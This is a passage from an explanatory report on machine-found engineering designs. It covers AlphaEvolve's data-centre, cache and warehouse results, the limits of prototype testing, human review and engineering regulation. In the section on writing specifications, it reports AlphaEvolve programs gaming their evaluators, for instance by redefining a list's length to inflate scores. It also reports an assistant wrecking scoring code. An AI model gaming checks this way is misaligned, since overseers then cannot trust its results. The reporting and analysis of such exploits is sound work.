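Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi, at the University of Southern California, also design radio chips as patterns of pixels, but without a learned model. Their program starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral and adds or removes metal at random. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if the circuit improves (Gruet, 2026, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*).

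Chenna says that generating enough training data for a surrogate would take decades, because the program uses up to seven layers of metal. One component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts, the number of ways to fill in about 1,076 pixels. But a surrogate needs to be trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, and Sengupta's group trained a useful one for simpler structures, so the size of the design space alone does not rule out the method.

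The choice between direct search and a surrogate depends partly on how many designs a team expects to need. If a simulation takes one minute on one computer, a direct search that needs 5,000 simulations takes about three and a half days per design. A surrogate that needs 200,000 training examples takes 139 days to prepare but can then produce each design in minutes, so it becomes faster overall after about 40 designs. Direct search has no surrogate error to exploit, although it can still exploit errors in the simulator.

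Tower Semiconductor manufactured Chenna's chips using its standard process. They include a power amplifier that is more than 30% efficient at car radar frequencies, and a low-noise amplifier for 5G and planned 6G bands. Gruet, writing for the university's engineering school, reports that the low-noise amplifier performs better than conventional methods had achieved. The power amplifier's efficiency shows that it works well, but the article does not give a figure for a comparable human design, so readers cannot tell how much better it is.

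A gain in one component is also smaller when engineers measure the whole product. Chenna points out that doubling a power amplifier's efficiency could noticeably extend a phone's battery life. If the amplifier used 40% of the phone's power, doubling its efficiency would cut the phone's consumption by 20% and make the battery last 25% longer. If it used only 10%, the battery would last about 5% longer.

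Neither Chenna nor Hashemi can explain why the patterns work, and Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, can't say why the computer's designs are better. Engineers can use a chip without an explanation under the conditions in which they measured it. An explanation would help them predict whether the chip will still work under other conditions, such as a higher temperature or a slightly different metal thickness. Without one, they have to test more conditions. Sengupta's group faces a similar problem, and he has said that some of its designs still need human correction.

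### Working electronics without a human baseline

A prototype can also be evidence of competence even if nobody claims that it beats an expert's design. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes three devices Claude designed: a handheld virtual pet, a speakerphone and a voice-assistant hub. All three worked without corrections to their circuits. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) identifies the model and reports that the test covered component selection, circuit-board layout and firmware, the software that runs on a device's chips.

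Diode Computers, which designs and manufactures circuit boards, had been working with Anthropic on these skills. Anthropic says that a little over a year earlier, its models could not reliably lay out a circuit board and struggled to design parts that fitted together.

Circuit boards are hard to get right the first time, because one swapped connection or missing component can stop a board from working. Suppose each device required 100 decisions, and a single wrong one would stop it from working. If the model got 1% of decisions wrong, each board would have a 37% chance of working (0.99¹⁰⁰), and all three would work only 5% of the time. Three working boards therefore suggest an error rate below 1% per decision, as long as the company did not try other devices and leave out the failures.

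The three successes are weaker evidence of how often the model's next design would work, because the same calculation shows they are still just about consistent with a success rate of 37% per board. Other types of device could also be harder, since a model can learn from many published examples of speakerphones but few of an unusual medical sensor.

A working speakerphone prototype is not evidence that Claude's designs are better or worse than a human engineer's. A fair comparison would give experienced engineers the same specification and measure sound quality, power use, cost, size and design time. The sound test could easily be done blind, without telling listeners who designed each speakerphone.

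### What one prototype leaves untested

A working prototype is one example of a design, built once and tested under limited conditions, so several kinds of failure could still appear later.

Manufactured copies of a design always differ slightly. Suppose a new amplifier measures 5% better than the human baseline, and copies of each design typically vary by 4% around their average. If only one copy of each was measured, the uncertainty in the difference is √2 × 4%, or about 5.7%, so the gain could easily be chance. With six copies of each, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages falls to 4% × √(2/6), or about 2.3%, and a 5% gain becomes fairly convincing.

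Optimised designs can be especially sensitive to this variation, because a search usually pushes them to the limits of the constraints. For example, every steel cantilever that the search found sinks by exactly the permitted 5 mm. If a factory made thousands of them with widths scattered evenly around the intended value, about half would be slightly too narrow and would sink too far. A single prototype that happened to be slightly too wide would still pass.

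Some properties change proportionally more than the dimensions they depend on. A cantilever's buckling load is proportional to the cube of its width, so a beam that is 10% too thin has a 27% lower buckling load. The redesigned beam would still carry its 1,000 N load at that width, because the search produced a design with a buckling load of 2,000 N. Engineers can include manufacturing variation in the search, as Thompson did by using several chips, or add a safety margin afterwards and accept a slightly heavier or less efficient product.

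A test that lasts a day cannot show how a design will perform after years of use. Metals crack under repeated loads, plastics become brittle and electronic components drift from their original values. The magnesium stent is designed to change gradually, so expanding a new one in a laboratory would test only the start of its working life.

Engineers speed up ageing where they can. For many electronic failures that heat accelerates, they estimate the speed-up with

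AF = exp[(E_a / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where E_a is the energy needed to start the damaging process, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a typical E_a of 0.7 electronvolts, a component ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C, so 1,000 hours in an oven represent nearly nine years of use. But the formula applies only to processes with roughly the assumed energy. It gives no warning of corrosion from moisture, or of a screw that vibration slowly loosens, so engineers test for those separately. An unfamiliar design may also wear out in a way for which nobody has chosen a test.

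**Rare conditions.** If a harmful combination of conditions occurs on average once in 10,000 hours, a 100-hour test has a 1% chance of encountering it. Engineers can create some of these conditions deliberately by running a device hot, lowering its battery voltage or exposing it to radio interference. Thompson's circuit would have failed such a test once the temperature left its narrow working range. Nehme and colleagues included a few small disturbances in simulation, but on the real courses the only variation came from chance differences in the battery and the starting position.

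The number of units also limits what a test can say about rare faults. If n units all pass, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If one unit is tested and does not fail, this shows with 95% confidence only that the design's failure rate is below 95%. Three units without a failure lower that limit to 63%, 59 lower it to 5%, and about 3,000 lower it to 0.1%. Few companies can build thousands of copies only to test them, so much of the evidence about rare faults comes from products that customers already use.

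## What operation in service shows

Years of daily use expose products to conditions that no test programme included. Much of the published evidence about machine-found designs in service concerns programs that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centres. Of these, the scheduling rule has the longest record.

### A scheduling rule with four terms

Google's Borg software decides which machine runs each computing job. A poor choice can strand capacity. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job fits, and those processors stay idle until an old job finishes.

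Engineers had worked on this problem for years. According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), Borg began with a variation of a published algorithm and later moved to a hybrid meant to leave fewer unusable gaps. AlphaEvolve started from the rule then in production. For each machine with room for the job, the new rule published by Google DeepMind calculates

c = CPU the job needs / CPU free on the machine

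m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of free capacity. The two ratios favour machines where the job would take equal shares of the free CPU and free memory. The table shows the scores for a job that needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB.

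| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 CPUs, 128 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.00 |
| 8 CPUs, 128 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.88 |

The machine with 8 CPUs and 128 GB ranks last because the job would leave it with 4 CPUs and 112 GB, a combination few jobs can use. More surprisingly, the machine that the job would fill exactly ranks below two emptier ones. This ranking may suit Google's mix of jobs, but an engineer can spot it from the formula in a few minutes and ask whether it is acceptable. The engineer can also see that the formula divides by zero for a job that requests no memory.

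A neural network would spread the same preferences over many weights, so engineers would have to test cases to find such behaviour. Google DeepMind chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning partly because code is easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. In this case, the rule also performed better.

During the search, a simulator scored candidates on historical snapshots of jobs and capacity across Google's fleet. Engineers then tested the winner on newer workloads that the search had not used. It beat the production rule, and they released it to the whole fleet. The risk was limited because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

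### How firm the 0.7% is

After the release, Google measured that it was recovering an average of 0.7% of its computing resources. Google DeepMind writes that this measurement confirmed the simulator's results, but gives no simulated figure, measurement period, margin of error or method of comparison.

Those details matter, as a different change to Borg shows. In *LAVA*, Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024) describe a human-designed scheduler that predicts how long each virtual machine (a rented share of a physical computer) will run. They found it hard to attribute improvements to their change because workloads and capacity were constantly changing.

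The usual remedy is an A/B test, which applies the new rule to half the machines and the old rule to the other half. But Google's measure of stranding is accurate only for a whole pool of machines, so Ling and colleagues compared one pool with a statistical forecast of how it would have behaved without the change. Stranded CPU fell by 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 5.5%. An effect of 0.7% would have been too small to detect in that pool. If other pools are about as noisy and vary independently, averaging the results from 13 of them would reduce the margin of error to about 0.7 percentage points. Google has many more pools than that, so it could have measured the scheduling rule's effect.

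The stranding measure is also partly a simulation. Software takes the current state of a pool, simulates adding typical virtual machines until no more fit, and measures the resources left over. If the 0.7% came from a similar calculation, it describes room for extra jobs, whether or not Google filled it.

Other changes made at the same time also make a design's effect harder to measure. AlphaEvolve's rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025. Ling and colleagues' scheduler, which also reduces stranding, spread across the fleet for one family of virtual machines in roughly the same period. If both ran on the same machines, some of the gain in a simple before-and-after comparison for one could have come from the other.

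Even a good simulator can overstate a gain. Ling and colleagues ran Borg's production code in a simulator on recorded workloads from 24 pools and predicted an average increase of 6.1 percentage points in empty machines. The fleet-wide release produced an increase of 4 points, a third less than predicted. They still consider the simulation confirmed, which is reasonable because the pools and dates may have differed. The 0.7% figure is probably right in direction and rough size, but its precision is unknown.

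### Later results from AlphaEvolve

In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced results for a processor cache, a database and a customer's warehouse. They rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Result | Reported gain | Baseline | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache policy | found in two days instead of months | estimated human effort | simulation |
| Spanner database | 20% lower write amplification | probably the previous rules | not stated |
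| Warehouse routing | 10.4% | the company's previous algorithm | probably recorded tours |

**Cache policy.** A cache is a small, fast memory on a processor, and its replacement policy decides what to discard when it is full. The announcement's wording closely matches that of *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which describes using AlphaEvolve to design such policies. On recordings of 11 Google workloads, a simulated four-core processor ran 8.2% faster with the policy found in two days than with the standard policy, which discards whatever has gone unused longest. The best earlier policy, SHiP, gained 2.9%.

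The search used 20 million instructions from each workload, and the final test used 75 million from the same 11 workloads. A 3 GHz core that completes one instruction per cycle would run 75 million in 25 milliseconds. The test therefore covered longer runs but no new programs. An earlier policy in the same project had appeared to lead by 3 to 4% because a gap in the simulator allowed some data to be lost instead of written to memory. In service, losing that data would have corrupted users' data.

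Google's Spanner database collects new data in sorted files and later merges them, a process called compaction. Each merge rewrites old data. If a user changes 1 GB and the database writes 10 GB in total, its write amplification is 10. Google DeepMind reports a 20% reduction, which would lower that to 8, but does not say whether it measured the reduction in operation or in a test.

The figure also doesn't show whether the change slowed reading or increased storage use. As *Multi-Queue SSD I/O Modeling & Its Implications for Data Structure Design* (2025) explains, compaction makes reading faster and saves space but requires extra writing. A database can therefore reduce its writing just by compacting less often. To show a real improvement, Google would have to report reading speed and storage use as well.

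**Warehouse routing.** FM Logistic uses an algorithm found by AlphaEvolve to group orders in a Polish warehouse with more than 17,700 picking locations, so that operators on electric trucks travel less. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) reports that the search scored candidates on 60 recorded tours, with penalties for overloading a truck or leaving old orders waiting. It mentions no separate tours for the final test, so part of the 10.4% gain may be due to the winning algorithm happening to suit those 60 tours.

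FM Logistic (2026) reports that the algorithm has cut picking distance by 10.4% since it went into production in early 2026, exactly the same figure as in the original test. A new measurement in the warehouse would probably have differed slightly, so this looks like the test result repeated. The reported saving of over 15,000 km a year must be a projection, since the algorithm had not yet run for a year.

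Google has better evidence for a 2025 result, a rule AlphaEvolve wrote for dividing up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini models. The search timed candidates on real TPUs, using half of a set of problem sizes collected from users, and engineers tested the winner on the other half. The rule made the calculation 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

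### What long exposure adds and what averages hide

Service can reveal faults too rare for any test to find. Borg handles 10 to 100 requests for virtual machines per second in each cluster, according to Ling and colleagues. At the lower rate, one cluster handles about 315 million requests a year. If none of them triggers a particular fault, and the requests are independent, the fault rate is below about one in 100 million requests, with 95% confidence.

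This works for faults that somebody would notice. A crash is obvious, but nobody sees that a job went to a slightly worse machine, and a good average can conceal many such losses. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, tested this on recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Language models wrote rules for accepting or rejecting requests to a GPU with limited room. For each stream of requests, the researchers calculated

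Δ = cost under the new rule − cost under the old rule

where the old rule was first come, first served, and a negative Δ is an improvement. When the search minimised the average Δ, the resulting rules were 29.8% better on average on later days of traffic. But they were worse than the old rule on 7.5% of streams, and over the worst 5% of streams they lost an average of 9.2%. The rules turned away small requests to save room for more valuable ones, which failed when the stream ended early.

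Karimi and colleagues then had the search minimise the average Δ over only the worst 5% of streams. The new rules did worse than first come, first served on fewer than 0.01% of streams, but the average gain fell to 12.3%. That may be a good trade-off for a service many people depend on.

The scheduling rule's 0.7% is also an average. It would be the same if 90% of clusters gained 1% and the rest lost 2%. Variation on that scale is plausible, since A/B tests of Ling and colleagues' scheduler showed gains of 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points in three pools. Google would need to check each cluster's results to find any clusters that had become worse.

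### Who reports the gains

Nearly all these figures come from the companies that developed, sold or bought the designs. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) presents favourable accounts from 16 organisations, some describing production systems and others early tests on benchmark data. The post does not give the number of organisations that tried AlphaEvolve, so these 16 could be most of them or a small minority.

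The warehouse result appears in several Google posts, on FM Logistic's website and in the trade press, including Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’*. All of these accounts rely on the two companies involved, so the repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Accounts also differ on details. In May 2026 Google DeepMind credited AlphaEvolve with 10% accuracy gains at the advertising company WPP, and in July Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius put the gains at 5 to 10%. Google DeepMind's announcement says AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert effort on the matrix multiplication rule, while the technical paper, dated two days later, says several months.

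Published reports of failures are much harder to find. Google's announcements of May 2025, May 2026 and July 2026 do not mention any design that Google or a customer withdrew. That is weak evidence that none failed, because a company has little reason to announce that it tried a new design and went back to the old one. The tokamak controller that strained its reactor comes close to a withdrawn design, but it was part of an experiment rather than a product in service.

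### Staged release and rollback

Software companies limit the damage from a bad change by releasing it in stages. Ling and colleagues' scheduler went through five:

1. They simulated it on recorded workloads.
2. A canary release, which goes to a small part of the system first, tested the complete software.
3. A/B tests in three pools compared it with the old scheduler.
4. It ran on whole pools, to check that dividing the machines had not distorted the results.
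5. It went to the rest of the fleet for one family of virtual machines.

A side-by-side comparison largely solves the problem of other changes happening at the same time, because new hardware or a busy holiday affects both the old and new designs. FM Logistic could run one cheaply by alternating its old and new algorithms from shift to shift for a few weeks.

If a problem appears, engineers can roll back to the previous version. Dionne (2023), in *[release/16.x][libc++] Revert the bitset sort optimization*, removed a sorting method from a release of a widely used C++ library. The method could access memory outside its permitted range when a program supplied a faulty comparison rule. Nothing indicates that a machine found this method, but engineers could withdraw a machine-found one in the same way.

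A design is harder to withdraw when it is built into hardware. Google cannot remove AlphaEvolve's simplified circuit from TPUs it has already made, and a cache policy is just as permanent once it is in silicon. But designers can leave some settings adjustable. Gupta and colleagues identified 13 such settings in one of their cache policies. Tuning them for each program raised simulated speed by a further 1.5%, and engineers could also use them to turn down a feature that caused trouble.

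Bridges and implants are harder still to test in service. Engineers can load a new bridge gradually, but they cannot run half of its traffic over the old design to compare the two, or switch back when cracks appear ten years later. Doctors can introduce an implant in stages and compare it with an older one in a clinical trial, but rare failures require very large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new stent reduces a failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group. A single Borg cluster could handle that many requests in under 20 minutes. If the new stent turned out to be worse, withdrawing it would protect future patients but not those who already had it.

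## Human review and sign-off

Some designs are hard to withdraw once they are in use, so someone has to judge them beforehand. People affect a machine-found design when they write the specification and set up the simulation, inspect candidates, try to work out why the best one performs well, and accept responsibility for using it.

### Writing the specification

Whoever writes the objective, the limits and the scoring code can catch an omission before a search exploits it. An engineer who lists the ways a cantilever can fail will probably include buckling, and the search will then not select the 2 mm beam. But people can only include the failures they think of, and even experts rarely specify a problem correctly on the first attempt.

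The best direct evidence comes from *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve. All were faculty or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. After a 45-minute introduction, each worked for three months on problems of their own choice. The researchers logged every experiment, followed a shared discussion channel and interviewed participants after three or four weeks.

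The participants created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. Many were corrections of earlier ones. A participant would start a short run, see what the search was doing, stop it, change the scoring and start again. They would commit to a run of several days only after many such rounds. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", because people discovered what they wanted by watching the search.

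One participant wanted to slice every edge of a geometric shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The score counted only whole cuts, so it did not reflect progress towards removing one. The participant asked about partial scores, such as credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". Google's team then proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges. A score that is easier to search can be a worse proxy for the real goal, and recognizing that risk here took a mathematician who knew the problem.

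Another participant reported that a program "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". In Python, the language AlphaEvolve works in, a program can define its own kind of list and set the number that the standard length function returns for it. Suppose an evaluator checks that every point in a list obeys some rule, then uses the list's length as the score. A program could return five valid points in a list whose reported length is a million. This exploit works even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator. A reviewer would find the problem at once by printing the list, but not by reading only the scoring code. The evaluator can block the trick by accepting only plain data, such as a text file of coordinates, and counting the points itself.

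A critique agent checked each set-up for exploits before the search began, using a list of patterns that AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen. It caught many of the common exploits, but others appeared during the runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues do not report what share of exploits the agent caught, and they acknowledge that the evidence for such tools is limited.

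One participant reported that the assistant that helped them write their scoring code sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code" when asked to update a single function. Engineers who use such an assistant should therefore compare each version of the scoring code with the last. They should also test the code on cases with known answers, since weaker models have accepted simulation set-ups that measured the wrong thing.

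Google DeepMind studied its own product without a comparison group, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how much the interface helps. Review is also easier in mathematics than in engineering, because a mathematician can check a finished list of points exactly, while an engineer cannot confirm a simulated strain by looking at the part.

### Inspecting candidates

A reviewer can notice things that the evaluator never measured, such as a bolt that no spanner can reach. The mathematicians seldom read the winning programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. Instead, they looked at pictures, the mathematical objects the programs produced, and how the scores had changed over time. This left some questions unanswered. One mathematician could not tell whether a good result came from luck or from a new strategy worth studying. Examining one result more closely is unlikely to settle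 that, but repeating the search might.

Radio-chip designers also have to catch faulty candidates. Kaushik Sengupta, whose Princeton group designs the chips that look like QR codes, said that the AI can produce both efficient arrangements and ones that don't work. "There are pitfalls that still require human designers to correct," he said in a university release that SciTechDaily republished as *AI's Strange Chip Designs Are Faster, Smarter, and Game-Changing* (2025). In the same release he said that people "cannot really understand" the designs. Both statements can be true, because an engineer can see from a simulation that a metal pattern blocks a frequency it should pass without knowing which part of the pattern causes the fault. Correcting it may take trial and error. Sengupta gave no figure for how many designs needed correction.

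A reviewer can also defer too readily to the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. An engineer makes an error of commission by accepting an inflated strength figure, and an error of omission by never asking about buckling because the software gave no warning.

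It is uncertain how far this applies to engineers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Engineers' expertise may protect them too, but perhaps less with an unconventional design, which is partly outside their experience.

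There are few controlled studies of design review, and the closest ones tested students. In *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022), 100 mechanical engineering students worked on a series of trusses, which are frameworks of connected bars. For each truss, a student chose the next change to improve the ratio of strength to weight, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 80% of the time for half the students and 20% of the time for the rest.

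With the poor AI, less confident students relied on it more for most of the session. Their actual skill was not clearly related to how much they relied on it. It is hard to tell whether low confidence led to reliance or resulted from it, because students lost points by following bad advice, which could have lowered their confidence. The students were also weak reviewers. Judging by their scores, they picked a helpful change only about a third of the time before seeing any advice. They were told after every choice whether it was right, but the reviewer of a bridge or an implant may not find out for years.

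Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* reports experiments in which teams designing truss bridges with AI help outperformed unaided teams at first, but later did no better or did worse. People also tended to blame themselves for the AI's poor advice, which could make them keep following it.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good design because it looks odd. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists, to pick the best AI-generated drone for a task. The students judged the same drones from 3D pictures, performance figures, and both together. In one problem they had to choose between a conventional drone and an odd-looking one that performed better in simulation. The published statistics imply the following results.

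| What the students saw | Share who chose the odd-looking drone |
|---|---|
| Pictures only | 11% |
| Performance figures only | 97% |
| Both | 65% |

Seeing pictures as well as numbers led about a third of the students who had chosen the odd-looking drone to abandon it. Across the study, students preferred symmetrical drones with all their propellers on one level. One student wrote of another high-scoring design, "I don't think it would actually work in real life".

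Xu and colleagues count the design that the simulator scored higher as the right answer, so the study can't show whether such doubts were mistaken. Some were at least reasonable, because one task required a drone that could cope with crosswinds and the students' performance figures did not cover them. A search also tends to produce designs that its simulator overrates, and an engineer's sense that a design looks wrong is partly independent of the simulator's errors. Flying both drones would have shown whether the pictures gave the students useful information or only biased them.

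Until someone runs that test, reviewers can do as Xu and colleagues suggest and judge the numbers before looking at the pictures. An engineer who then wants to reject a high-scoring design should have to name a suspected fault, such as vibration in an off-centre arm, so that someone can check for it.

Deciding before seeing the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It does not eliminate the problem, because the students in Chong and colleagues' study decided first and the less confident ones still relied more on the poor AI. For a structural part, an engineer could write down the likely failure modes and a rough strength estimate before opening the simulation results. The cantilever's buckling load, for example, takes a few minutes to calculate by hand.

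### Whether anyone has to understand the design

Engineers disagree about whether to accept a design that nobody can explain. Some think that without an explanation, nobody can predict when the design will fail. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) comes close to this view in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which require engineers to ensure that an AI tool's results can be "fully understood, replicated, and, if necessary, reproduced by the licensee".

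The opposing view is that thorough tests are enough, as they have been for many older technologies. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They knew from experience that it worked and what its common side effects were.

Thompson's tone-sorting circuit gives some support both to requiring an explanation of a design and to relying on tests. He never fully explained the circuit, and it stopped working properly outside a temperature range about 10 °C wide, which is the kind of hidden limit people worry about in unexplained designs. But he found that limit by changing the temperature, without needing an explanation. Tests are enough when engineers know which conditions to vary and have the means to vary them.

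The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how tests can mislead. Its makers repeatedly pressurised a section of the cabin, which survived some 16,000 simulated flights. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, the first after about 1,290 flights and the second after about 900. Investigators found that the makers had earlier overloaded the test section to check its strength. The overload had stretched the metal around the most stressed points, which made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service. To interpret the test correctly, the makers would have had to understand how the overload affected the metal.

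Reviewers can understand why a design works and still miss how it will fail. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had an accepted theory of why its slender deck could carry its loads, but the theory treated wind as a steady sideways push. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the deck twisted until it broke apart in a wind of about 68 km/h. Similarly, it is easy to explain why the 2 mm cantilever is stiff for its weight, but that explanation doesn't reveal that the beam will buckle.

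Engineers need to know how a design could fail more than they need to know why it scores well. They can often find out how it could fail without knowing why it scores well. For example, they can check an oddly shaped metal bracket for overload, buckling, fatigue and corrosion as they would any other bracket. For a digital circuit, formal proof can show that it functions as specified. The case for requiring an explanation of why a design works is strongest when tests can't cover the conditions that matter, as with a bridge that has to stand for a century.

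Engineers can also apply an explanation to new designs. Mario Krenn, who later led the search for gravitational-wave detectors, helped write Melvin, a program that designed quantum-optics experiments. One of its layouts looked wrong to the physicists, and when they worked out why it succeeded, they found a general method, published in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity". The method links particles of light by overlapping their paths, so that nobody can tell which crystal produced them. Physicists can now use it without running the program. The side-lit arms in many of the detector layouts may be reusable in the same way.

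Some of the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve also wanted to find ideas they could reuse. One studied a group of related programs "to understand what this idea was", hoping to apply it elsewhere. Chenna and Hashemi have no reusable principle for their radio chips, so a new frequency band may need a new search.

A language model can supply an explanation with every design, but reviewers should not accept it without checking. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* recommends testing whether an explanation reflects the evidence that led to the decision, whether it helps reviewers to judge, and whether it stays the same when someone rewords the input. Engineers can test an explanation of a physical design more directly by reversing the change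 it describes. If an agent attributes a stent's lower strain to wider crowns, an engineer can restore the original width, keep everything else the same and see whether the strain rises again.

### The licensed engineer's duty

*System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* divides the work on a new chip among three roles. Evaluators establish which claims the evidence supports, lead architects answer for the technical recommendation, and a named person or body has the authority to go ahead and accept the remaining risk. This division is useful because the people who ran a search have a stake in the winning design. It also stops a company from treating a passed test as a decision to go ahead.

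In the United States, a licensed engineer is legally responsible for the plans for buildings, bridges and other public works, and applies a personal seal to them. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge", which means directing the work and making or supervising its decisions. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects the engineer to be involved from conception to completion, and an engineer who only reviews finished drawings does not meet its definition.

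NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the definition to a hypothetical case. An engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. NSPE's ethics board decided that using the tool was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. The board compared proper use of AI to supervising an intern, where the engineer sets the constraints, challenges the recommendations and understands the result before accepting it.

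By that standard, an engineer who only checks the drawings of a finished machine-found bridge, however carefully, would not be in responsible charge, but one who chose the loads, limits and evaluator and questioned the results during the search probably would be. The board found no general duty to tell clients about the use of AI, though it encouraged engineers to consider doing so. Disclosing a machine search is useful because the client can then ask how many candidates it tried and which evaluator scored them.

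NCEES, the national council of the boards that license engineers, adopted a position in 2025 that engineers must make "independent checks" of AI output before using it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors (2026) sent this position to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, noting that Idaho had not adopted it as law. Under North Carolina's stricter guidelines, an engineer should be able to reproduce AI output without any AI program. Most machine-found structures could pass if that means confirming a beam's strength with ordinary software, but very few could if it means arriving at the same unusual shape unaided.

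The engineering industry accepts that the licensed engineer remains responsible however much AI contributes (ACEC Research Institute, *Leading Through AI Risk*, 2026). It is less clear how much checking is enough. In *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025), Raybon, the head of Florida's engineering board, asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" an algorithm's product.

Most American states don't require a licence for engineers who design products for their employer, so chips, robots and data-centre software seldom need a licensed engineer's seal. Government regulators, rather than licensed engineers, decide whether to approve aircraft and medical devices.

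### Aircraft parts and medical devices

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve a part on evidence that it meets their airworthiness rules. The strength rules are the same whether a person or a program drew the shape. A large aeroplane's structure must carry the highest load expected in service without harmful permanent bending, and 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing. If the highest expected load on the steel cantilever were 1,000 N, it would have to survive 1,500 N. The 2 mm version would buckle at 84 N, but the version that buckles at 2,000 N could pass.

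Both agencies allow manufacturers to rely on structural analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer must test the structure. This is a sensible rule for machine-found parts because it requires more physical evidence for an unfamiliar shape without forbidding the shape or requiring anyone to explain it.

The strength of the material needs statistical evidence too. For a part whose failure would bring down the structure, the design value must be one that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. Without any assumption about how strength varies, this takes 299 samples, because

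0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If fewer than 99% of samples would exceed a given strength, the chance that all 299 exceed it is under 5%. Engineers can test fewer samples if strength follows a known distribution, and they can reuse the results for other parts made from the same material by the same process.

Flight software has to be easier to explain than a bracket, which can have a curve that nobody can justify. Under DO-178C, the standard that both agencies accept, developers of the most critical software must trace the code to written requirements and test every condition that affects a decision in it. A flight-control program therefore cannot contain a function that serves no stated requirement. Developers may use an unapproved tool to write the code as long as people or approved tools fully verify its output. A machine-found program of several thousand lines could meet this standard only after someone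 worked out what each part was for.

EASA requires companies that design aircraft to have a second person independently check the evidence of compliance. The FAA lets authorised engineers approve some technical data on its behalf. In both systems, a named person or organisation remains accountable.

Medical regulators likewise judge the device and the maker's evidence. To sell a high-risk implant such as a coronary stent in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the implant is safe and effective, usually with clinical results. A lower-risk device can often qualify by being substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but equivalence is harder to show if an unusual shape raises new safety questions.

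For permanent stents, FDA guidance recommends fatigue tests equivalent to ten years of heartbeats. At 72 beats a minute this comes to

72 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 10 ≈ 378 million cycles

A dissolving magnesium stent needs a different test, which covers the months when it has to hold the vessel open and the period when it breaks up. The agent that redesigned the stent tried to reduce the strain from a single expansion, so its success would answer only a small part of the FDA's questions.

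### When designs arrive faster than people can read them

A single AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. At 400 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work, to read 20,000 programs of 1,000 lines each. People can therefore review only the few designs that score best.

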